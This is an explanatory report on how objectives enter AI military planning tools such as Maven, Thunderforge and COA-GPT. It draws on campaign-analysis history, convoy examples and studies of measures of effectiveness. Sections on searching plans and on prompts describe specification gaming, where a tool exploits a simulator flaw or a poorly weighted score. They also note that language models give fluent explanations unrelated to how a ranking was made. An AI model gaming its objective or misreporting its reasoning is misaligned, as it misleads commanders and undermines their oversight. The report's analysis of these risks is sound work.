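# Specifying objectives for AI military decision support: lessons from the history of campaign analysis

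## What campaign analysis is and how it measures success

AI decision support is software that uses AI to gather information, propose options or rank them for human decision-makers. Armed forces now use such tools to analyse missions, propose plans and play wargames. Any tool that ranks plans applies some objective, even if nobody wrote it down. Military objectives are hard to specify well because casualties, harm to civilians, the risk of a wider war and the political purpose of the fighting all matter but have no common unit. Analysts have tried to quantify these considerations since the Second World War, with mostly discouraging results, and anyone who specifies an objective for an AI tool takes on the same task.

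The analysts work in operations research, which uses data and mathematical models to advise commanders on how to run military operations. In *Are We Winning?*, a history from the research organisation CNA, Mushen and Schroden (2014) quote the US doctrinal definition, which gives the field's aim as "a scientific basis for decision on action to improve military operations". They also distinguish it from the related field of systems analysis. An operations researcher tends to work on making a given system run effectively, while a systems analyst asks whether it is the right system for the job.

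Analysts use campaign analysis to judge whether a force can reach its objectives through a series of linked operations, which they model over days to months. *Campaign Analysis*, an overview from the Military Operations Research Society (MORS), contrasts this with studies of single missions, which seldom cover more than three days. A campaign study also covers a large area, at least several provinces of a country, and includes a mix of assets such as ships, aircraft, satellites and ground units, with at least two sides competing. The usual methods are wargames, in which people play the sides, and computer simulation. *Improving U.S. Navy Campaign Analyses with Big Data* (Morgan, Schramm and colleagues, 2018) uses Guadalcanal to illustrate the scale of a campaign. Land, sea, air and submarine forces fought there for seven months in 1942 and 1943 while resupply and construction continued, and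 all of these activities contributed to the final outcome.

N81, the assessment division of the US Navy's headquarters staff, is responsible for the Navy's campaign analysis. Its studies support an annual budget that Morgan and colleagues put at over $160 billion. The Center for Army Analysis uses a theatre-level model to assess military plans, according to MORS's *2022 Campaign Analysis Workshop*. Scholars of international security also use campaign analysis, usually with much simpler models.

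### How a campaign study runs

Scholars used campaign analysis for decades before anyone formally defined it. Tecott and Halterman (2021), in *The Case for Campaign Analysis*, describe it as a method for answering questions about military operations, in which the analyst builds a model and uses set techniques to handle what is uncertain. They divide it into six steps: the analyst selects a question, develops a scenario, builds a model, assigns values to the model's inputs, tests how much changing those values affects the answer, and presents the results.

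Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), one of two studies that Tecott and Halterman reran and extended, shows the steps on a small scale. Wu used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test whether China could count on retaliating after a first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984 or by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found retaliation far from assured, and inferred that China's own standard for effective deterrence must be very low. A model can estimate how likely retaliation is, but it can't determine what likelihood is enough. Beijing had made that judgment itself, apparently accepting a level that many strategists would reject.

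None of the six steps is specifically for choosing the measure. Analysts choose it partly when they pose the question and partly when they decide what the model will record, so they can easily choose it without much thought.

The assumptions in a campaign analysis need at least as much scrutiny as the model. During the Cold War, many analysts held that the Warsaw Pact heavily outnumbered NATO on the ground. In *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?*, Posen (1988) measured the strength of the same forces differently, giving NATO credit for its greater effort in command and logistics. Using what he considered reasonable assumptions about mobilisation, Posen found the two sides roughly equal.

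Each step takes much more work at the Navy's scale. Morgan and colleagues describe studies built on STORM, a simulation that includes chance events, so two runs with identical inputs can end differently. Such campaign simulations can have as many as 100,000 inputs, many of them estimates. N81 gets these inputs from up to 20 other models, along with tests and live exercises. Operators and subject-matter experts work out how commanders on both sides would behave, and modellers turn that into rules. Then the analysts run the simulation repeatedly and check each run against a list of success conditions.

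The published illustration is a training scenario called Punic, a modern war loosely based on Rome and Carthage, with friendly forces labelled Blue and hostile forces Red. One condition for success is that Blue loses no aircraft carriers. A run fails this condition whether Blue loses one carrier or three, although the display shows the number lost. In runs where Blue destroyed more of Red's advanced anti-aircraft missile sites, it also tended to lose more aircraft. An analyst who scored plans only on missile sites destroyed would miss those added losses.

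Analysts run a model repeatedly to reduce the effect of chance on its results. Navy analysts used to default to 30 runs, a common rule of thumb for estimating averages, but Morgan and colleagues replaced it with a procedure that keeps adding runs until an estimate is precise enough. The change matters most for rare disasters, because if no carrier is lost in 30 runs, the true chance of loss could still be nearly one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence. More runs don't correct a wrong input, such as a missile's range, so analysts also do sensitivity tests, in which they change the input and run the model again. They can't try every combination of thousands of uncertain inputs, so they use designed experiments, which vary many inputs at once in a planned pattern.

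None of this shows that the model is right. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compare a simulation of a possible future war with ground truth, and that its credibility rests largely on the judgment of human experts. Experts also supplied many of the rules, so a mistake they share can go uncorrected throughout the study. *Modeling for Campaign Analysis* (Hillestad, Bennett and Moore, 1996) criticized the military for sometimes using its models with unrealistic expectations or too little analysis of the results. Faster computers help analysts examine results more thoroughly, but they may well make expectations more unrealistic.

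### The terms, with one convoy

An invented example can help explain the remaining terms. A navy has to supply a besieged island by convoy for one month. It has 40 merchant ships, each able to carry 5,000 tons.

A measure of effectiveness is a quantity meant to show whether an action is achieving its purpose. Here it could be the tons of cargo unloaded on the island. A measure of performance, such as the number of escort patrols sailed, shows whether a task was carried out, whatever its effect. ALSSA Center's *Operation Assessment* (2026), the current manual shared by the US services, ties measures of effectiveness to effects and measures of performance to tasks. In one of its naval examples, the purpose is to deter an enemy from entering an area. The measure of effectiveness is how often, where and in what strength the force meets enemy vessels and aircraft there. One measure of performance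 is the share of the planned combat power that has arrived. The manual assigns intelligence staff to collect measures of effectiveness and current-operations staff to track measures of performance. That division may help explain why measures of performance crowd out measures of effectiveness, since a navy already knows how many patrols it sailed but has to find out what they did to the enemy.

The navy ultimately wants the island to hold out, which depends on morale, disease and whether the cargo was flour or furniture, as well as on tonnage. Tonnage is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of something that matters but is hard to measure. Most measures of effectiveness are proxies to some degree. Pirnie and Gardiner (1996), in *An Objectives-Based Approach to Military Campaign Analysis*, arrange objectives in a hierarchy that runs from fundamental national goals through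 military objectives and commanders' missions down to tasks. Success is easier to measure at the lower levels, but at each level the analyst assumes that success there serves the level above.

A constraint is a limit that a plan must respect no matter how much breaking it would help. For example, a convoy may be forbidden to cross a neutral country's waters, no matter how many days that would save.

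An objective function is the rule that turns the outcomes of a plan into a score that a tool tries to raise. For the convoy it could be

score = tons unloaded − w × ships lost,

where w is the number of tons the navy would give up to save one ship. The table applies this rule to three plans, using expected losses and two values of w.

| Plan | Ships sailing | Ships lost | Tons unloaded | Score if w = 2,000 | Score if w = 10,000 |
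|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern route | 40 | 4 | 180,000 | 172,000 | 140,000 |
| Longer southern route | 34 | 1 | 165,000 | 163,000 | 155,000 |
| Neutral strait | 40 | 0 | 200,000 | excluded | excluded |

The northern route wins at the lower weight and the southern route at the higher one. They tie at 5,000 tons per ship, because the northern route delivers 15,000 more tons and loses three more ships. Oceanographic data can't determine the right value of w, since it depends on how much the navy values ships and crews. Leaving ship losses out of the formula is also a choice of weight, because it sets w to zero. The strait would win at any weight if the constraint didn't rule it out, so a tool that never received the constraint would recommend the strait by a clear margin.

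### From wartime science to language models

US forces began using operations research on a large scale in the Second World War, and its best-known problems included convoys and submarines. Robert McNamara, who came to the Pentagon from Ford in 1961, combined it with systems analysis. His staff used the same quantitative methods in Vietnam, where the count of enemy dead was the primary measure of progress from 1966 to 1968. After that war, according to Mushen and Schroden, the Pentagon largely stopped measuring operations and instead compared its forces with the Soviet Union's. In the 1990s, greater computing power revived the effort to quantify operations, through an approach called effects-based operations, in which planners start from the effect they want on the enemy. This approach had much the same problem in Iraq and Afghanistan as quantitative methods had in Vietnam, because centralised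 numbers missed local context. Mushen and Schroden compare this history to a pendulum swinging between quantitative methods and commanders' judgment.

AI tools fall somewhere between the two ends of that swing. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a US think tank, used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 to simulate a war over Taiwan 100 times in each of four versions of the world, and sorted the endings into classes such as Blue victory, Red victory, stalemate and mutual negotiation. The output is a chart of percentages, much like that of an older campaign study, but it comes from a language model's text-based reasoning, whereas a simulation like STORM has explicit rules that an analyst can inspect. People still choose the classes of ending and judge which are worse.

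### Three uses of a measure

Militaries use the same numerical measure to compare plans before acting, to judge progress during a war, and to reward units or software. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of US joint planning doctrine, covers the first two uses, stating that assessments measure the effectiveness of operations and project the expected effectiveness of plans. A measure that works well enough for comparing plans can fail badly when used to reward units or software.

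In the tonnage example, the staff drew up the northern and southern plans using ordinary seamanship and did not design either one to score well on tonnage. Both plans carry the same mix of cargo, so tonnage leaves out about the same amount about the island's needs for each, and the error mostly cancels when the plans are compared. An officer also reads the winning plan before anyone sails.

Judging progress, which the services call operations assessment, is harder. The figures now come from the field, often from people with a stake in them, and the enemy and the weather also affect them. CIMIC-COE, NATO's centre for civil-military cooperation, adds that the force has to be on track to reach the intended state within the planned time. For example, the island may get its full tonnage, but a week after the bread runs out. Mushen and Schroden report that some senior commanders in recent wars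 chose metrics and shaped assessments to fit the message they wanted to send to policymakers and the public. They also observe that demand for assessment rises when progress is hard to see, so the pressure on the figures is greatest when they are least reliable.

Now suppose the navy promotes convoy commanders on tonnage. Commanders start to favor heavy cargo, and coal crowds out medicine. This can happen without anyone lying, although some people will lie. In Vietnam, some units inflated their body counts to please higher headquarters. The body count began as a way to judge progress and became a way to judge units, though its definition stayed the same. Tonnage was linked to survival while commanders loaded ships for other reasons, but that link breaks once they load ships to raise their tonnage.

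Software can break the link between a plan's score and its real worth simply by searching through many plans, without any motive to do so. Suppose a plan's score is its real worth plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one. The better-scoring of two plans has an expected score of about 0.8, and the best of a million has an expected score of about 6.9. Half of each score is error, so the expected overstatement grows from 0.4 to 3.4. The winning plan in this example is still good, only less good than it looks. The problem is worse when a few errors are far larger than any real difference between plans. Suppose a convoy simulator credits cargo as soon as a ship enters the harbour, but the port has cranes for only ten ships. A human planner would never send in all 40 ships at once, but a search over a million schedules will find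 the schedule that does and rank it first. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective while failing its purpose.

A score used to compare plans can easily become a reward without anyone noticing, because the formula and the staff officer's screen may be the same in both cases. When a tool ranks three courses of action (candidate plans) written by a staff, the score is used to compare them. The score acts as a reward, as it does for the commander seeking promotion, when a tool generates its own plans and keeps whichever scores highest, or when a model's training rewarded high scores.

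## Finding where an AI planning tool gets its objective

In the convoy example, the objective function fits on one line, and an officer who disagrees with the weight on ships can change it. The AI tools that US commands use in late 2026 are much larger and combine data feeds, ranking rules, simulations and language models. Any of these parts can introduce an objective, often one set by someone who has never met the commander. To find the objective, a staff first has to know what each tool does.

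### The tools in use in late 2026

The most widely used AI planning tool is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 project to search drone video for militants. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how users carry out a strike with it. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone imagery. A user selects the target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare them on time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

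Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024, and that commanders can now have it list targets of a given kind, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the software can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

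Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport) had licences by early 2026, and NATO allies use the system too. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). One badly chosen ranking rule can therefore affect far more decisions than it could when each office had its own software.

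Thunderforge is closer to campaign planning. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave the AI company Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025, and DefenseScoop (2025) named the Pacific and European commands as the first users. It uses agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes agents that simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". An *IEEE Spectrum* article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* adds that several agents critique a war plan from the perspective of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners overlooked. Pacific Command tried parts of Thunderforge in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. The command then planned to use Thunderforge's simulation and plan assessment in the annual Pacific Sentry exercise,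 according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. Using a score to critique a plan that officers wrote is fairly safe, but refining plans until the score stops rising risks specification gaming.

A newer programme, Agent Network, went to the Pacific, Southern and European commands in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, stresses that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Even if that is true, the software may still do much of the selection. An agent that reads 5,000 reports and shows a commander three options has used some standard to rank everything it left out. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*,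 notes persistent concern about the power and governance of such agents. The programme also extends beyond targeting, with a range that the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, describes as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The Air Force wants agents in its wargames as well. In November 2025 it asked industry for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a game and play against each other, against people or alongside them. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the tools for exploring friendly courses of action would work equally well for the enemy's. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that he also hopes to build personas of individual commanders. Each of these entities needs an objective. For the enemy's forces, American analysts will have to supply it from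 intelligence and guesswork, and a wrong guess about what the enemy wants can make a poor plan look good.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's examples from outside the United States include Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with both strategic and tactical tools. Most of these support targeting. According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military said that one Israeli system could produce around 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year. A proposal by South Korean defence researchers goes further toward planning. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) describe a system in which a language model reads the operational plan and carries out mission analysis, the early step in which a staff states the problem, tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. If the model overlooks a limit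 in the text, such as the ban on the neutral strait in the convoy example, that limit never reaches the software that searches for plans.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

US planners made unprecedented use of AI in the air war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) compares it with the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and finds a tempo more than twice as high. The Iraq comparison is probably the better guide because it compares two real campaigns.

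Classified use of Maven also rose 89 percent from one month to the next, according to Pentagon figures in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. At one point users went through about 20 billion tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word that a language model processes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 war, though the corps showed this in exercises rather than combat.

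The language models' contribution is less clear. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* covers a Pentagon statement crediting Grok, another company's model, with a part in the campaign. The difference between the two accounts of Claude matters for finding the objective. If a model sets priorities, its criteria for importance help determine what gets bombed first. If it only summarises, those criteria still determine which reports an analyst reads, but the analyst has more chance to notice something odd.

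All the published numbers are measures of performance. They show that the force found and struck targets quickly and with few people. The White House broke the 13,000 down into more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets, 1,450 industrial ones and others, which shows what the bombs were aimed at but little about what Iran could no longer do. The total also doesn't show mistakes such as the first-day strike on a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, as saying that commands use targeting systems mainly for efficiency, "generating as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". In his view, the systems don't address whether more and faster strikes bring victory, and leaders have confused efficiency with winning.

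Events since then give that view some support. O'Connor reports that in late November 2026 Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the effectively blockaded Strait of Hormuz. Blaming Maven for this would be unfair, because political leaders chose the war and its aims, and a slower targeting process might have done no better. But staff could not have used the figures that the software made easiest to collect to judge whether the strikes were working.

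### Five entry points

Objectives enter these tools in at least five places. The table shows roughly who sets them in each place and how much control a commander has, though contracts and classification rules will change this for particular tools.

| Entry point | Who usually sets it | Can a commander read it? | Can a commander change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward or ranking rule | Developers | Yes, if the developer discloses it | Usually only by asking the developer |
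| A simulation's score | Modellers and scenario designers | The victory conditions, yes; the thousands of inputs behind them, hardly | The conditions, with an analyst's help |
| Prompt and commander's intent | Developers write the standing instructions, staff write the mission | The mission text, yes; the standing instructions, not always | The mission text, within minutes |
| Grading rubric | Developers and testers | Yes, if they disclose it | Not once it has shaped the model |
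| The language model's training | The AI company | No | Only by switching or retraining the model |

An AI planning tool usually gets its objective from several sources at once, and they may not agree. A 2024 Army research project published both its prompt and its reward, so readers can compare them line by line.

### A reward on paper: COA-GPT

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the Army Research Laboratory had a language model write courses of action for a battle in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The friendly side has 16 units, most of them armour, and the enemy has 17. A river with four bridges divides the map, and the friendly force has to attack across it while the enemy defends the bridges.

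The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that is long out of date, read a description of the mission, the terrain and the forces and gave each friendly unit one command. The game then played the battle out with those commands fixed. The researchers scored each battle with a simple reward:

score = 10 × (units crossing a bridge + enemy units destroyed − retreats across a bridge − friendly units lost).

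Suppose, as an invented example, that in one plan all 16 friendly units cross, all 17 enemy units are destroyed and 10 friendly units are lost. The plan scores 160 + 170 − 100 = 230. In a second plan, 10 units cross, 12 enemy units are destroyed and no friendly units are lost, for a score of 100 + 120 = 220. The formula would rank the first plan higher even though it loses nearly two-thirds of the friendly force. If the penalty for a lost unit were 12 points instead of 10, the first plan would score 210 and rank below the second. The paper does not tie the figure of 10 to a commander's view of what a unit is worth, and it looks like a round number chosen for convenience.

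The retreat penalty stops a unit from collecting points by driving back and forth over a bridge. But it also means that a battered unit that withdraws across the river to save itself loses 10 points, the same as a unit that stays and is destroyed. If the unit that stays destroys one more enemy first, staying scores 10 points better than withdrawing. Software that learned from this reward would therefore have no reason to pull a failing attack back over the river, unless it predicted that the survivors would cross again later.

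The score also counts an armoured unit the same as a scout. It doesn't include the length of the battle or the state of the bridges, and there are no civilians. The mission text in the prompt ends with an order to "ultimately seize objective OBJ Lion East", a place in the top right corner of the map, but no points depend on getting there. This omission may do little harm in this battle, since a force that has destroyed every defender can drive to the objective unopposed. It would matter a great deal in an operation where the force had to go around the defenders to take the objective.

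The language model worked from the mission text and was not trained on this reward, which the researchers used afterwards to judge the plans. The older systems in the comparison were trained by reinforcement learning, in which software plays a game repeatedly and adjusts itself to raise its reward. One of them had played 112,000 simulated battles. The same battle therefore had two objectives, one written in the mission text and one defined by points, and the headline result is measured in points.

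COA-GPT did well on that count. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the tool and ran each plan ten times. Working from text alone, with no human help, the tool beat every earlier AI system on average score. After people commented on the plans, its best version scored within 3.4 percent of a human expert who played the game live.

COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the systems it was compared with, even after the human comments. The human expert had the fewest friendly losses of all and destroyed the most enemies. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more because it gives each unit one order at the start, while its competitors could adjust throughout. That is a plausible and fair defence of the model, but not of the score. COA-GPT destroyed about as many enemy units as the earlier systems and lost more of its own, so under this formula its lead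 over them must have come largely from getting more units across the river, which a reader who saw only the total would mistake for better generalship.

Goecks and Waytowich nevertheless conclude that the plans align with the commander's intent. The plans followed the comments people made, which is some evidence of this. The score is weak evidence because the reward leaves out the place the commander wanted to take. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports that the laboratory was still trying out COA-GPT in July 2026, in an Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California.

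### Simulations and rubrics

A reward like COA-GPT's is at least short enough to read, but when a large simulation produces the score, a word such as "victory" can obscure the objective. Scale AI, Thunderforge's maker, writes in a brochure that fully developed agents will run millions of physics-based simulations and optimise courses of action "to maximize the probability of victory". This is a vendor's forecast, and Scale AI has an obvious interest in making the technology sound impressive. Taken literally, though, it describes an objective function, with the tool trying many plans and keeping the one that wins most often.

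The tool's choice then depends on what counts as a win. Suppose victory means that Blue still holds an island on day 30. Plan A wins 81 percent of runs and loses two aircraft carriers on average, while Plan B wins 80 percent and loses none. Most admirals would take Plan B, but the tool will choose Plan A. More computing power makes that choice more certain, because with a million runs per plan the error from chance is under a tenth of a percentage point. Adding the condition that Blue loses no carriers, as Navy analysts did in their Punic scenario, would fix this case, but someone has to think of the condition first. The phrase "physics-based" also suggests that some conditions will probably be unavailable, since physics can determine whether a missile reaches a ship but not how a government responds when the ship sinks.

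Game-playing agents have the same dependence. The Marine Corps scheduled a tournament from December 2026 to April 2027 in which service members play against an AI built on computational game theory, the mathematics of choosing well against an adversary who is also choosing. According to the announcement quoted in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026), the AI will adapt instead of following a script. These methods need a value for each way the game can end. This works in a tournament because the players want to win the game as its designers scored it. If a military staff later used the same agent to test a real plan, its moves would still be based on the tournament's scoring, which might not match the plan's objectives.

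The Marines' tournament also includes a language model that reviews the game data with players and points out their strengths and weaknesses. To do this, it needs a standard of good play, which could be a rubric, the fourth row of the table. A rubric is a checklist for grading written work, such as a plan or a mission analysis. Developers use rubrics to compare versions of a tool and can also train a model to score well on one. Suppose a rubric gives a mark for listing at least three risks. A model trained on it will list three risks, whether the operation has one or nine, and an officer who reads the list months later cannot tell why it always stops at three.

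### The prompt and the commander's intent

The prompt is the easiest entry point for a commander to use. In COA-GPT, people changed a plan by typing a sentence. They first told the tool to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, then to send most of the ground units toward the enemy artillery. The average score rose, and scores varied less from plan to plan. Neither instruction mentioned friendly losses, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have protected its own side better if asked.

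The standing instructions, which a commander using the tool might never see, did touch on losses. Goecks and Waytowich told the model to explain in each plan's overview why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. These are the usual military tests for a course of action, and "acceptable" means that the plan balances cost and risk with the advantage gained. The instructions give no number or example to show what balance is good enough. Because the model must explain why each plan passes, every plan comes with an argument in its favour. A staff officer who reads "this plan is acceptable because..." should give the statement little weight as evidence, since the instructions required it.

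Maven now has many prompts because users can build their own agents without writing code. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe numerous units acquiring and experimenting with AI tools on their own, which they consider good for innovation but a challenge for coordination. Each agent follows a prompt that somebody wrote, perhaps in an afternoon, and these prompts may set different objectives. One unit's agent may look for the fastest way to resupply artillery, while another's looks for the way that exposes the fewest trucks. These prompts are easy to read and change if people know they exist.

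Commanders have an established way of stating an objective in words, called commander's intent. It is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan fails. It works because subordinates have years of shared training to fill in what the statement leaves out. Software that tests thousands of plans in a simulator can't use such a statement until it is turned into a score, which programmers have had to do by hand.

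Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, tried to automate this step. Their tool analyses the language and grammar of a freely written intent to find the relevant information. It then gives the commander a partly visual back brief, the restatement of an order that a subordinate gives to show they have understood it. Finally, it builds a computable measure of effectiveness that a simulator can use to score plans. The team devised a numerical test of how well the tool interpreted an intent and showed the results to platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade. The commanders appreciated the feedback and were positively surprised by how much the tool could interpret.

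This is encouraging, but it supports a narrower claim than the title suggests. A platoon is a few dozen soldiers, and its commander's intent is likely to include a place, a time and an enemy. The intent for a campaign may be to restore deterrence or reassure an ally, and better parsing won't settle what those words mean. The commanders judged whether the tool had understood them, which doesn't establish that they would choose the plan that scores highest on the resulting measure. Schadd and colleagues call the measure a first step.

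The back brief is probably the most useful part, and it could also show the trade-offs the tool would make. An admiral might write that the convoy must keep the island supplied "without undue risk to shipping". The tool might then value a ship at 2,000 tons of cargo, which a correct map of the routes and the island would not reveal. A better back brief would show that, with this intent, the tool ranks the northern route first, although it loses three more ships to deliver 15,000 more tons. Even an admiral who has never thought in tons per ship can tell at once whether that choice is wrong.

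### What the model learned in training

The language model uses its training to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. When a Maven user asks for targets ranked by strategic importance without defining it, the standard for importance may come from a rule that Palantir or the command has written. If there is no such rule, it comes from the books, news reports and web pages the model learned from, and from later training in which its maker rewarded some answers over others. The vaguer the instruction, the more the ranking depends on this training, and no one, including the commander, can read the standard directly from the model as they could read a formula.

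One response is to train the model on better material. EdgeRunner AI, a startup founded by veterans, released an agent tool called WarClaw in 2026 that former operators and experts had trained on real military tasks, according to Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026). This training bases the tool's output on how people who know the work do it. But it doesn't make the tool's objective easier to read, and veterans of one kind of war may teach it preferences poorly suited to another.

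This part of the objective can also change overnight. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon moved to drop Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on Claude's use, and that in May 2026 it raised the number of AI vendors it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. Palantir says its software works with many models, so a staff's screen, prompt and data can all stay the same while a different model does the ranking. The easiest precaution is to keep a set of old requests and run them through both models before the switch. If the new model moves a power station from fortieth on the target list to fourth, somebody should find out why before anyone orders a strike on it.

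Asking the software for its reasons has limited value. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that military software must log why it chose one course of action over another, and that buyers should reject vendors whose "proprietary reasoning" is hard to audit. Such a log can be exact for a hand-written rule, down to the points for each bridge, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation for any ranking that may have little to do with how the ranking was produced. A more reliable check is to change one fact in the request, such as the number of friendly units a plan would lose, and see whether the ranking changes.

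## Choosing a measure that fits the purpose

Once a staff has found the objective inside a planning tool, it has to decide whether that objective is the right one. The answer depends on the purpose of the action and the level of command at which the staff should judge success. People can overlook these points even though they seem obvious. In one of the best-known cases from the Second World War, an argument over a simple piece of equipment lasted nearly a year, largely because people were looking at the wrong number.

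### Guns that missed and nets that worked

*Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) describes how air attacks seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean early in the war. The obvious answer was to add anti-aircraft guns and crews, and some ships got them. But the guns were expensive and were needed elsewhere, and the gunners, who had little training, shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 percent of attacks. Merchant crews felt somewhat safer with a gun aboard, but judged by that figure, the guns hardly seemed worth installing.

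Because the guns were there to protect the ships, analysts then went back to the reports and compared ships that fired with ships that had no gun or didn't use it. In low-level attacks, the bombing was considerably less accurate against ships that fired, and firing cut a ship's chance of being sunk by more than half. The results for dive-bombing were the same. That settled the argument in favour of the guns. The 4 percent figure was correct, but it left out the guns' main benefit, which was spoiling the attackers' aim.

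Nobody assigned ships at random to fire or hold fire, which weakens the comparison. Some of the ships that didn't fire may have been taken by surprise, which would have made them easier targets whether or not they had guns. The effect is so large that surprise probably doesn't explain all of it. The analysis also didn't determine whether the same guns would have been more useful elsewhere.

Anti-torpedo nets had the opposite history. Merchant ships in the Atlantic hung the nets from booms. The nets stopped about 85 percent of Germany's electric torpedoes but only 20 percent of its air-propelled ones. U-boats carried the two types in a ratio of about 60 to 40, so the nets would stop 59 percent of the torpedoes that hit them. Because the nets covered three-quarters of the ship, the overall protection was 44 percent. This looked like a strong case for fitting nets to every merchant ship.

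By the time analysts reviewed the programme, about 590 ships had nets and U-boats had torpedoed 25 of those ships, ten of which had their nets out. Morse and Kimball credit the nets with saving the equivalent of more than three ships and their cargoes. That is roughly what we would expect from the 44 percent figure, so the nets worked. But fitting them had cost about twice as much as the ships and cargoes they saved, not counting maintenance. The nets also slowed the ships and used up fuel. The analysts recommended against fitting nets to any more ships.

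At least 12 of the 25 torpedoed ships weren't using their nets when hit. If all 25 had used them with the same success, the savings would have been about two and a half times as large, enough to repay the initial cost but perhaps not the upkeep and lost time. The review therefore measured the value of the nets as crews actually used them, which testing a net against a torpedo could not have shown.

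### What to divide by

The purpose of a convoy was to get ships across the ocean, so the right measure of its safety was the percentage of ships lost on the crossing. Counting the ships sunk in each attack could mislead. Raw data showed that an attack sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one, but the same number is a smaller share of a large convoy. Four sinkings, for example, are a fifth of a 20-ship convoy and only a fifteenth of a 60-ship one. Morse and Kimball remark that much of a problem is often solved once the analyst has decided on the criterion.

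They give a similar example from the air search for submarines. In one region, aircraft made many more contacts close to shore than farther out. This was only because nearly all the flying was close to shore, but the planning officers didn't have the figures to show it, and they might have sent even more aircraft there on the basis of the contact reports. The inner zone had three-quarters of the flying and the outer zone less than 1 percent, yet the inner zone produced only a tenth as many contacts per hour flown.

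An AI tool that allocates patrols based on past contacts could make the same mistake and then reinforce it, because extra flights inshore produce more contacts there for the tool to learn from.

### When a unit's best choice harms the larger effort

The criterion problem is how to choose a test for preferring one plan to another. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, the RAND Corporation economist Hitch (1953) complained that analysts usually solved it by assuming the first plausible formula that came to mind, or by trying several and compromising among the results. He thought this could make their calculations worse than useless, since even a precise calculation answers the wrong question if the criterion is wrong.

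The problem is hardest in large organisations, where most decisions are sub-optimizations. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, defines sub-optimization as choosing from a fairly narrow list of options at any administrative level below the highest. Headquarters has to delegate because it cannot weigh every use of every ship and aircraft. Delegation does harm when a lower level judges its options by a criterion that conflicts with the higher level's goals.

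Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, shows how this can happen with convoy escorts. Suppose an analyst judges a screen of escorts by the probability that it keeps enemy submarines out. Keeping all the ships in harbour would score well. If the analyst forbids that, the best-scoring plan is an extremely dense screen. Dense screens need so many escorts that only a few screens can be formed, and too little shipping may get across the Atlantic. The analyst could add another constraint to rule that out, but Hitch advises distrusting any criterion that needs repeated constraints to avoid absurd results.

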